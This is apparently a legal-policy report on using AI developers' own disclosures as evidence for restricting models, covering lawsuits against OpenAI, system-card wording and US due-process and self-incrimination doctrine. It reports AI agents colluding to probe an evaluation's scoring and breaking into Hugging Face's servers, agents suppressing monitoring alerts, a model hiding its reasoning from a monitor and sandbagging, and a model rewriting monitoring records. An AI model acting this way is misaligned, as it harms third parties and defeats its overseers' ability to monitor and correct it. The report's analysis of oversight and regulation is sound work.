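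Officials had evidence of the attack itself from the victim, Hugging Face, and did not have to rely on OpenAI's account. On 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI and cited Hugging Face's interim technical report, in which the company counted more than 17,000 "attacker actions" and described how an agent had taken over a machine at an outside infrastructure provider and used it to launch the attack. Fifteen states joined the coalition, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident.

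Their letter also shows the risk of relying on an early account. The attorneys general wrote that the agents had broken in to steal an answer key and cheat on their evaluation. Three weeks later METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), based on what the agents did and wrote. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. This difference probably doesn't matter to a claim that OpenAI let its agents break into someone else's servers, but it could matter a good deal to an official deciding what the models are likely to do next and which safeguard would stop them.

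### The statements in California's complaint

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena that month, which he made public on 1 October. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* described the subpoena as part of a broader probe of the cybersecurity risks from OpenAI's models. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

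In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law covers unfair and fraudulent business practices as well as unlawful ones. A public nuisance is a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The caption names the statutes behind both claims but not SB 53.

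Under the Unfair Competition Law, a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the Attorney General doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on it or lost money. A company's public statements are therefore central to the case. For public nuisance, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's testing creates a substantial and unreasonable harm to the public. He can also use OpenAI's statements here, mainly as evidence of what the company knew and how often its controls failed.

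| OpenAI's statement | How the state got it | What it helps the state to argue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assurances that it tested models in secure sandboxes, under strict control and with constant oversight | Public statements | OpenAI misled the public |
| Warnings, over nearly a decade, about AI-powered cyberattacks | Public statements | OpenAI knew of the danger, so the attack was foreseeable |
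| Its account that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack | OpenAI's account of the incident | Monitoring was inadequate, whatever OpenAI had promised |
| A report in October that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring | Publication by OpenAI | The assurances were deceptive and the danger continues |
| Research published about a month later, finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable | Publication by OpenAI | The danger will probably grow |
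| An admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | Told to the Attorney General's Office | The Hugging Face attack was not an isolated failure |

Bonta uses OpenAI's admissions to argue that its assurances were false. For example, OpenAI allegedly promised constant oversight of its experiments, and later said that it had learned from the victim, days after the attack, that it had lost control. If the state proves that OpenAI made both statements, a judge could conclude with little outside evidence that the oversight wasn't constant. OpenAI could still argue that its assurances described its general practice and that nobody would read them as a guarantee.

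The October report is close to the engineer's finding, except that OpenAI's agents could suppress the alerts themselves. OpenAI published its finding, and about six weeks later Attorney General Bonta cited it against the company. If OpenAI had put the finding only in its confidential summary to Cal OES, Bonta could not have found it on the company's website. OpenAI may have reported it there too, but those filings aren't public.

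Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If those policies included commitments in its published safety framework, the same conduct could violate SB 53, and the state would then be relying on a mandated document.

In the complaint, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI "has lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, his press statement called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and a document from his office described it as one of at least 80 reported cyber incidents. These descriptions differ, since an agent that opens a web page it wasn't supposed to reach might count as a loss of control, but few people would call that a cyberattack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI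 reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 attacks.

Still, the number is higher than the total OpenAI had disclosed publicly, and higher than outside researchers had found, as NPR reported. In the passage about the admission, the Attorney General doesn't say whether it came in answer to a subpoena or in a meeting. OpenAI says it briefed his office several times, so either is possible. The difference might not matter to a court, but it affects how companies will behave, because a company that volunteers a damaging number in a briefing and then sees it in a complaint may disclose less at the next briefing.

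Bonta alleges that the subpoenas produced little beyond publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages from OpenAI to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, also reported the allegation that OpenAI withheld details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If this is right, the state used its power to compel evidence and mostly got statements that OpenAI had already chosen to publish. OpenAI denies stonewalling.

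The state doesn't rely only on OpenAI. Bonta alleges that both the company and third parties have identified similar attacks since July, and he quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". According to the Los Angeles Times, his office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. These are all still allegations. The complaint makes them "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for facts that a plaintiff believes but doesn't claim to have witnessed.

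### What California wants, and OpenAI's reply

The state wants injunctions that would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Such an order would restrict how OpenAI may develop and test its models. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, restore money or property gained through unfair competition, and pay $2,500 for each violation.

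The injunction would probably matter far more than the penalties, but that depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted a violation for every user OpenAI misled, the total could be enormous.

Another possible benefit, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told KQED, is that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence to the other, could produce a fuller account of what happened (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Myrow added that this depends on the case not settling before trial. The suit began with OpenAI's own selective account, and discovery could bring out the logs behind it.

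OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out his company for a challenge that all the big labs had identified. He listed steps the company had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying misbehaving agents. He also said that OpenAI had not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. In reply, the state points to an agent that allegedly got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

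Pusateri's first argument has some force. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, which weakens Bonta's claim that OpenAI's internal culture alone explains the problem. But the admissions may also help the state. If every major lab had identified the problem early enough, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

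As of 17 November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law or created a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI's statements had supported a request for a restriction, but had not yet led to one.

### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, a product that people already use. The state Attorney General's office accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). According to PPC Land, the suit has ten counts, some under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and asks for penalties and an injunction. An injunction could set conditions on how OpenAI offers ChatGPT in the state.

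Florida also uses OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, had become too inclined to agree with its users. The state combines this with outside evidence, citing a study by the BBC, NPR and others which found errors or misrepresentation in about 45% of chatbot answers about world events, and a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, in which the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". OpenAI's admission came before any of the US reporting laws took effect, so it was voluntary.

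In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's office takes the unusual approach of alleging the defendants' public statements from "personal knowledge" and everything else on information and belief. An official who reads a blog post knows firsthand that the company published it, but doesn't have firsthand knowledge of what happened inside the company. This makes public statements convenient for opening a lawsuit, but reading them proves only that OpenAI made them. The state still has to show which statements were false and whether the company knew.

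The complaint refers to two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. According to Action News Jax, OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged these people to seek real-world support. By the time California filed, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, according to the Associated Press. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general had also sent the company requests for information on a wide range of topics. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

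### Federal and European inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has opened an investigation of the whole industry. Myrow said it followed the Hugging Face attack and warned that such investigations can take years. However, Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed the incident. If Axios is right, the disclosure can't have prompted the investigation, though it may well have changed what the FTC is asking. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so public safety claims like those in California's complaint could also become evidence in its investigation.

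The European Commission has made its first information requests. Under the AI Act, such a request can be the first step towards a restriction, though it is not one itself. Any answer would be evidence that an official asked for, even when it repeats what the company had already put in a mandated report.

### An accusation based on a mandated document

A private group has come closer than these governments to using a mandated document in the way SB 53 allows. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that month that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group said that the rating obliged OpenAI to have special safeguards in place against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its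 abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

As in the earlier example of the vetted customers, the accusation was based on the company's promise and its own rating of the model, so the group didn't need to show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify what it meant. The Midas Project could do no more than accuse OpenAI publicly, because SB 53 leaves enforcement to the Attorney General. If he brought such a case, the two sides would probably argue over the framework's wording, since OpenAI could hardly dispute its own rating.

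## Is a developer's report enough evidence to restrict a model?

A developer's report can justify a short or narrow restriction, especially if it includes detailed test results or logs. It will rarely justify a long ban on a model that the public can already use. Developers publish a good deal about what their models can do, but conclude that their safeguards make release acceptable. An official who wants a ban has to accept the findings and reject that conclusion, and doing so usually takes outside evidence. US courts ask whether the official gave reasons, whether the evidence supports them and, if the order came before a hearing, whether the danger was too urgent to wait for one. They don't require any particular kind of corroboration.

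### Ability, conduct and remaining risk

Besides what a model can do and has done, a report may cover the risk that remains after safeguards. For a model that is good at breaking into computers, the company might claim that criminals will probably use the released version to break into banks despite its filters. An official can't infer this risk from the model's ability or conduct alone, because it also depends on who gets access and how well the filters work. For example, few people can misuse a very capable model if the company keeps it on an isolated network.

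Test results often mix ability with conduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment with a honeypot, a planted target that a well-behaved model should leave alone. Astra seldom attacked the honeypot on its own, so the researchers ordered it to, and the resulting attacks show only ability. When they also told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), Astra wrote much less of it, and the monitor caught fewer attacks. The researchers had not told Astra to hide anything in that version of the test, so the hiding is evidence of conduct. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

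Developers rarely report that a model's remaining risk is unacceptable. A company that believed this would presumably hold the model back, and so would not publish a system card for it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". A transparency report will therefore usually contain evidence of ability, some evidence of conduct, and the company's assurance about the remaining risk. A less reassuring judgment is more likely to appear in an incident report or an internal-use summary.

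### The wording of the 2026 system cards

Companies describe dangerous abilities in several ways, which commit them to quite different things. The table compares the wording in the OpenAI and Anthropic documents above with OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's first announcement about Astra. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones.

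| Model and field | Date | Wording | What the company commits itself to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra, cyberattacks | 7 August | "cannot rule out" the Critical level | The early tests are compatible with the ability |
| Astra, cyberattacks | 1 September | "meets" the Critical threshold | The model has the ability, given the right tools and access |
| Astra, biology | 3 September | "precautionarily treated as High" | The company will apply the safeguards for that level |
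| Mythos 5, known weapons | 9 June | "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities | The company will apply the safeguards for that level |
| Mythos 5, new weapons | 9 June | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | The model can't replace most world-class experts |

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In August, OpenAI had only preliminary results, and wrote that it had reached its conclusion the night before. It had paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, but it had not found that the model met either condition for Critical.

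It made that finding twenty-five days later. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. That score was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI reported that in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that. The better evidence came from tests on real software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

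An official could rely on these results much more safely than on the August sentence, though they can be disputed. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of results may be compatible, since the testers chose different targets and may mean different things by "hardened". Still, the definition of Critical requires success against many hardened systems, so OpenAI's lawyers would quote Irregular if an official used the designation against the company.

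Anthropic's CB-2 finding has the opposite problem, because the label is more reassuring than the text under it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift", or seriously help, "well-resourced threat actors".

Its strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all three pairs with one, and the graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. However, reviewers found that Mythos 5 rarely produced new ideas, and that it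 carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic also had no way to test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before launch.

An official who read only the labels would worry about the wrong model, because the labels come from two companies' own rules and measure different things. OpenAI labeled Astra "High" in biology as a precaution, and that label concerns help for novices with known threats. Mythos 5 "does not cross" Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, yet Anthropic believes it could materially improve an expert team's chances of making one.

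The wording also changes over time. Anthropic again found that the successor model, Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2, this time "with some uncertainty". That wording doesn't show whether the company had become more confident since June or had only changed its phrasing. The June card's executive summary first gave the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", which Anthropic corrected on 25 June to "very low" to match a later section. An order quoting the original summary would have cited a risk level that the company now considers a mistake. An official should therefore cite the dated version and the detailed finding, and ask the company about any conflicting statements.

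### Should officials believe a damaging admission?

People seldom invent facts that harm themselves, so a damaging admission generally deserves more belief than a boast. This gives officials a reason to trust a developer that calls its own model dangerous only if the statement actually hurts the company, and many statements about dangerous abilities also help the company.

The Astra designation had drawbacks for OpenAI, which wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and that it would restrict the most advanced cyber functions at launch. But in the same announcement, OpenAI advertised a perfect benchmark score and the model's ability to find flaws that human developers had missed, which security firms will pay for. A company may also prefer to overstate a danger because understating it can bring worse penalties. Overstating it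 means spending money on unneeded safeguards, but if the company understates it and someone gets hurt, it may face lawsuits and, in California, a fine for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

Precautionary labels make this problem worse, because a company can apply one without believing that the model has the ability. Anthropic said it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". The label means that the company couldn't show the model was safe. That is a sensible reason to add safeguards, but weaker support for an official's finding that the model is dangerous. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its findings that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology, but said in the detailed section that it was treating the model as High as a precaution and that laboratory studies might change this.

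Precaution added 27 percentage points to Astra's score on one of the tests behind that label. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge and set 80% as the level of concern. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%.

The precautionary score is probably closer to the truth than the raw one, although OpenAI itself describes it as a conservative upper bound. The percentages imply that Astra got 38 questions right and declined about 16. It was therefore right on 86% of the 44 it answered, which is also above the level of concern. To finish below 80% on the whole test, it would have had to get fewer than 10 of the 16 refused questions right, which is possible if it refused the hardest ones. Some precautionary labels are correct, so an official shouldn't discount them all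 by the same amount.

The case for believing a developer's admission is strongest when the admission is specific and doesn't help sell the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary published with Astra, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The full card also covers sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on safety tests. When researchers told Astra to sandbag and avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one test, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This finding doesn't help sell Astra, and it weakens OpenAI's own favourable test results, so an official could reasonably believe it without waiting for a second source.

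A company's praise for its own safeguards needs more checking, because the company wants to sell the model. The cards already include some outside evidence. Four private firms tried to get around Astra's safeguards and found no way that met their criteria for a serious jailbreak. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the biology requests that it should have refused. Its answers to the other 17.1% weren't necessarily dangerous, since answers can vary widely in how much they help. An official who wanted to restrict Astra's biological functions could therefore learn more by reading those answers than by arguing over what "High" means.

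The same gap matters for Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but comes with extra safeguards. Evidence that Mythos 5 is dangerous without safeguards supports an order against Fable 5 only if people can get around Fable 5's safeguards. The jailbreak behind the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 mattered because it could have been evidence that they can, but the department did not show how well it worked.

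### How much a report should change an official's mind

The value of a report depends on how often the company would write the same thing about a safe model. Suppose officials have reason to think that 10% of new frontier models have a particular dangerous ability. Suppose also that when a model has the ability, its developer reports it as confirmed 50% of the time, not ruled out 30% of the time and ruled out 20% of the time. When a model lacks it, the figures are 2%, 28% and 70%.

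Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have the dangerous ability. Developers report it as "confirmed" for 50 of those models and for 18 of the 900 without it, so a model with a "confirmed" report has a 50 in 68 chance of having the ability, or about 74%. They report "not ruled out" for 30 models with the ability and 252 without it, which makes the chance about 11%. They report "clear" for 20 models with the ability and 630 without it, which makes the chance about 3%.

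In this example, "not ruled out" raises the official's estimate that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 11%, because developers use the phrase almost as often for safe models as for dangerous ones. If they used it for only 5% of safe models, it would raise the estimate to 40%. An official could roughly work out such rates by recording whether each company's provisional labels are later confirmed. OpenAI's August statement about Astra became a firm designation within a month, but we can't infer much about the company's habits from one case.

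The result also depends on the starting figure. If the model is the successor to one that came close to the threshold, 10% is probably too low. With a starting figure of 40%, a report of "not ruled out" raises the probability to about 42%, and "confirmed" raises it to about 94%.

An outside test can help far more than a closer reading of the developer's report. Suppose an independent laboratory uses a test that detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If a model starts with a 10% chance of being dangerous, a positive result would raise that chance to 50%, and a negative result would lower it to about 1%.

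| Developer's report | Chance of danger on the report alone | After a positive outside test | After a negative outside test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed | 74% | 96% | 24% |
| Not ruled out | 11% | 52% | 1% |
| Clear | 3% | 22% | Under 1% |

In the middle case, a positive test raises the probability that the model is dangerous to about 52%. This assumes that the laboratory's mistakes are unrelated to the developer's. If both had run ExploitBench on Astra, both might have been misled by Astra's memory of old flaws, and the second result would have added much less. Negative tests have a similar weakness, because a model that deliberately performed badly could mislead both the developer and the laboratory.

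An official must also weigh the harm each mistake would do. If 11% of models with a "cannot rule out" report are dangerous, there are about eight safe models for every dangerous one. Restricting all of them makes sense only if the benefit of stopping a dangerous model is more than eight times the harm of restricting a safe one. A two-week delay might meet that condition when a permanent ban would not. So a "cannot rule out" report can justify a brief pause for testing even though it is poor evidence that the model is dangerous.

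### Reasons and evidence

American law doesn't turn these percentages directly into a rule. A state attorney general who sues a developer generally has to persuade a judge that the alleged facts are more likely true than not. A federal agency that issues an order under a statute decides the facts itself, and a court then asks whether its decision was reasonable, so the agency can win even if the judge would have decided differently.

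The leading case on giving reasons is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, then dropped the rule because it expected most carmakers to install automatic belts that passengers could detach. The Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it never considered requiring airbags alone. The Court said an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", and can't justify a decision merely by reciting "substantial uncertainty".

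An order that merely repeated OpenAI's "cannot rule out" would be open to that objection. To defend its order, the agency would have to explain why the uncertainty called for action, for example because Astra's test scores were rising quickly and further testing would take three weeks. The order would also have to fit that explanation. In August the agency could easily have defended an order to keep Astra on isolated networks until testing was complete, since OpenAI had already adopted much the same precaution. A six-month ban on all uses would have needed a much stronger justification.

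The September documents would support a finding that Astra was dangerous, but an agency that banned it on that basis would have to explain why it believed what OpenAI said about the model's ability but not what it said about the safeguards. OpenAI's own system card offers some reasons. The company reported finding new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attacks, although it had since acted to block them. It also warned that its monitor might miss harmful behaviour or step in too late. The agency would then have to consider the obvious milder option of limiting the advanced cyber functions to vetted users. OpenAI was already planning this, so ignoring it would closely resemble the failure to consider airbags in State Farm.

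In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court held that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its field of expertise, at the frontiers of science. This deference would help an agency with its own AI testers far more than one that had only read a system card.

Some statutes, and most formal agency hearings, also require "substantial evidence". The Supreme Court defined this in *Consolidated Edison v. NLRB* (1938) as relevant evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion". Evidence can meet this standard without making the conclusion more likely than not. But since *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), courts have had to consider the whole record, including evidence against the agency's conclusion. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit has long treated this test and the *State Farm* test as much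 the same when deciding whether the facts support an agency's decision.

Astra's attacks on the browser and the operating system would probably count as substantial evidence of a dangerous ability, even with Irregular's doubts in the record. The August statement would be substantial evidence only that the ability was possible. That might be enough if the statute requires the agency to find a material risk that the model can carry out such attacks, but not if the agency has to find that the model "can" carry them out.

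The Mythos 5 card raises a different question, which is whether the agency could use the test results while rejecting the conclusion Anthropic drew from them. It could, if it explained its reasons. For instance, the statutory test might be whether a model gives serious help to weapons developers. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 does, but found that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. That private threshold doesn't bind an agency applying a different test.

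The FRONTIER Act requires "adequate evidence" for emergency orders but doesn't define the phrase. A court could borrow the definition from federal contracting rules, which use the same phrase for suspending a contractor and define it as information that supports a reasonable belief that "a particular act or omission has occurred". A detailed incident report would fit that definition well, but a report about what a model might be able to do would not, because nothing has occurred yet.

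### Acting before a hearing

Constitutional due process usually gives a company some chance to respond before the government takes away something valuable. The Supreme Court held in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) that how much of a chance depends on how much the company stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra procedure would prevent it, and how strongly the public interest weighs against delay.

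George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without an oral hearing. The Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough, in part because officials decided such cases mainly on standard, unbiased medical reports. The officials had also told him their tentative view and let him reply in writing.

A developer's report is neither standard nor unbiased, but because the developer wrote it, a hearing is less likely to reveal that the basic facts are wrong. If the engineer's company reports that its coding model rewrote the records that a monitoring program checks, it would need a hearing mainly to argue about what the finding means, rather than to dispute that this happened. It might say that it has since moved the records to a system the model can't reach, or that the official has misunderstood what the monitor was for. A written reply within a day or two could deal with much of this. A company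 that had reported only "cannot rule out" would have a stronger claim to be heard before any restriction, since the official would be drawing most of the conclusion.

When the danger is immediate, the government can act first and hold the hearing later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), coal companies challenged a law that let federal inspectors halt a mine if it posed an immediate danger to the public or threatened serious, imminent environmental harm. The Supreme Court upheld the law because the danger justified acting quickly, the statute specified what inspectors should look for, and mine operators could get a prompt review. The Secretary of the Interior had to answer requests for temporary relief within five days. Inspectors had apparently halted some mines by mistake, but the Court held that the possibility of error didn't make the procedure unconstitutional.

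A report would come closest to the mining case if it described an ongoing danger. Suppose OpenAI had discovered its agents while they were still inside Hugging Face's servers and had reported it that afternoon. An official could have ordered the company to shut the agents down and heard its objections the next day. Once OpenAI had stopped them, the case for acting without a hearing first would have been weaker, unless other agents were running under the same faulty controls.

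Harm that can't be undone is another reason to act quickly. If a company has confirmed that a model can help people develop nerve agents and plans to publish the model's weights on Friday, a hearing on Monday would come too late, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. If the company plans to offer the model only through its own servers, it can switch the model off later, so the regulator has less reason to restrict the model before a hearing.

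The engineer's finding falls in between. Her company's model has defeated its monitor for weeks and is still running, so the company can't be sure what else the model has done. That would probably support an immediate order to disconnect the model from sensitive systems until the monitor works again. It would support an immediate ban on using the model anywhere in the company much less strongly, since nobody has been hurt and nothing seems to have left the network.

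An outside finding can also justify a longer wait before the hearing. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), regulators had suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him, and the law gave them up to 90 days to decide whether to lift the suspension. The Supreme Court accepted the delay partly because the indictment came from an independent body, which made an arbitrary suspension less likely. A positive result from an independent laboratory might similarly justify a delay when the government restricts a model. If the government had only the developer's tentative report, a court would probably expect it to hold the hearing sooner.

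## Does the US Constitution limit compelling reports and using them against the developer?

The US Constitution does little to stop officials from using a developer's report to justify a civil order restricting its model. Developers have stronger objections to being made to write the report at all. Their best argument is that a law forcing a company to forecast catastrophic risk violates its freedom of speech. The Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination doesn't protect companies. It can protect an employee who signs a report, but only from criminal liability.

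Whether a government can compel a statement and whether it can use that statement against the speaker are separate questions, and it can win on one and lose on the other. In the 1970s, for example, Congress required people to report their own oil spills but barred prosecutors from using those reports in most criminal cases. When a company voluntarily publishes a blog post, only the question of use arises.

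### Companies and self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling a person "in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), a grand jury investigating the tobacco trade demanded papers from Edwin Hale, an officer of one of the companies. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't claim this protection on the company's behalf. It reasoned that states create corporations and keep the power to find out whether those corporations obey the law.

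Officers can't use their own privilege to protect company records either. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court cited an earlier case in which a company president had to give up the company's books even if his own entries in them disclosed his crime. *Braswell v. United States* (1988) extended this rule to the president and sole shareholder of two small companies. He had to produce their records even if the act of producing them would incriminate him, though prosecutors couldn't tell a jury that he had produced them.

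Under the Fifth Amendment, a state can therefore make the engineer's company report that its coding model rewrote the monitoring records, and can use the report against the company, even in a criminal trial.

### The engineer who signs

SB 53 puts the duty to report on the developer, so an engineer who signs an incident report does so on her employer's behalf. But if she had noticed the model breaking into a supplier's servers and kept it running, she might refuse to sign for fear of being prosecuted for a computer crime.

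A company would still have to report if an employee claimed the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), an officer of a food-supplement company answered the government's written questions in a civil case, and his answers gave prosecutors useful leads for a criminal one. The Supreme Court let his conviction stand because he had never claimed the privilege. The Court said that if he had, the company would have had to find someone else who could answer without fear of self-incrimination. An engineer whose answers could incriminate her would therefore need to claim the privilege before she signs the report.

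The privilege would matter more if a legislature put the duty on a named person, such as a chief safety officer. The government's best argument would then be the required-records doctrine from *Shapiro*. William Shapiro, a fruit and vegetable wholesaler, had to keep sales records under wartime price controls. When officials subpoenaed them in 1944, he handed them over under protest. According to Shapiro, officials used the customers' names to find evidence that he had made illegal tie-in sales, in which a buyer has to take one product to get another. The Court upheld his conviction. It held that the privilege would have covered his private papers but didn't cover these records, because a valid regulation required them and they concerned a trade he needed a licence to carry on.

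A model's logs might fit this doctrine, since developers normally keep them anyway. A newly written incident report fits much less well, for reasons the U.S. Supreme Court gave in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968). Federal law required professional gamblers to register with the tax authorities and pay $50 every year. Almost every state treated gambling as a crime, and tax offices gave prosecutors lists of those who had paid. James Marchetti neither registered nor paid, and a federal court convicted him.

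The Supreme Court reversed. The registration form asked for new information rather than records Marchetti already kept, so the Court saw little difference between the form and a demand for oral testimony. The information had no public character before the government asked for it. The law also targeted a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities". The government asked the Court to save the scheme by barring prosecutors from using the forms, but the Court refused because Congress had plainly wanted prosecutors to have the information.

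AI developers are not a suspect group in this sense, since training a large model is legal. In that respect they are closer to the motorists in the U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Byers* (1971). California required any driver in an accident that damaged property to stop and give a name and address. The state charged Byers with overtaking unsafely and with failing to stop, and both sides agreed that the unsafe overtaking had caused the accident. Stopping would have helped the police connect him with the unsafe overtaking.

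The California Supreme Court upheld the duty to stop on the condition that prosecutors not use what drivers disclosed. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that condition by five votes to four, but the majority didn't agree on a reason. Four justices reasoned that the risk of incrimination was small and that the law applied to millions of ordinary drivers. Justice Harlan, who supplied the fifth vote, accepted that Byers had faced a real risk of incrimination but voted against him because the law had a non-criminal purpose, couldn't work without self-reporting, and required very little disclosure.

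Harlan's opinion complicates the defense of a law that makes an individual file an AI incident report. SB 53 has a safety purpose, and officials often can't learn of an incident any other way. But its reporting form requires the reasons the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened, which is far more than a name and address. Harlan warned that a state could focus on criminal conduct through detailed questions just as effectively as by singling out gamblers. A chief safety officer with a personal duty to report would have a reasonable claim to the privilege against self-incrimination if the honest answer described her own crime, but a much weaker one if it described only a model's misbehavior.

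### The oil spill in *Ward*

In March 1975, oil escaped from a pit at a drilling site run by L. O. Ward near Enid, Oklahoma, and reached a creek that feeds the Arkansas River. Ward did business as L. O. Ward Oil & Gas Operations, but he was an individual, so unlike a corporation he could invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination.

Federal law required anyone in charge of such a site to report a spill immediately. Anyone who failed to do so faced a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Ward began cleaning up at once, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1980). He notified the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on 2 April, about ten days after the spill, and later sent a fuller written report. The EPA forwarded that report to the Coast Guard, which offered him a hearing and then imposed a civil penalty of $500.

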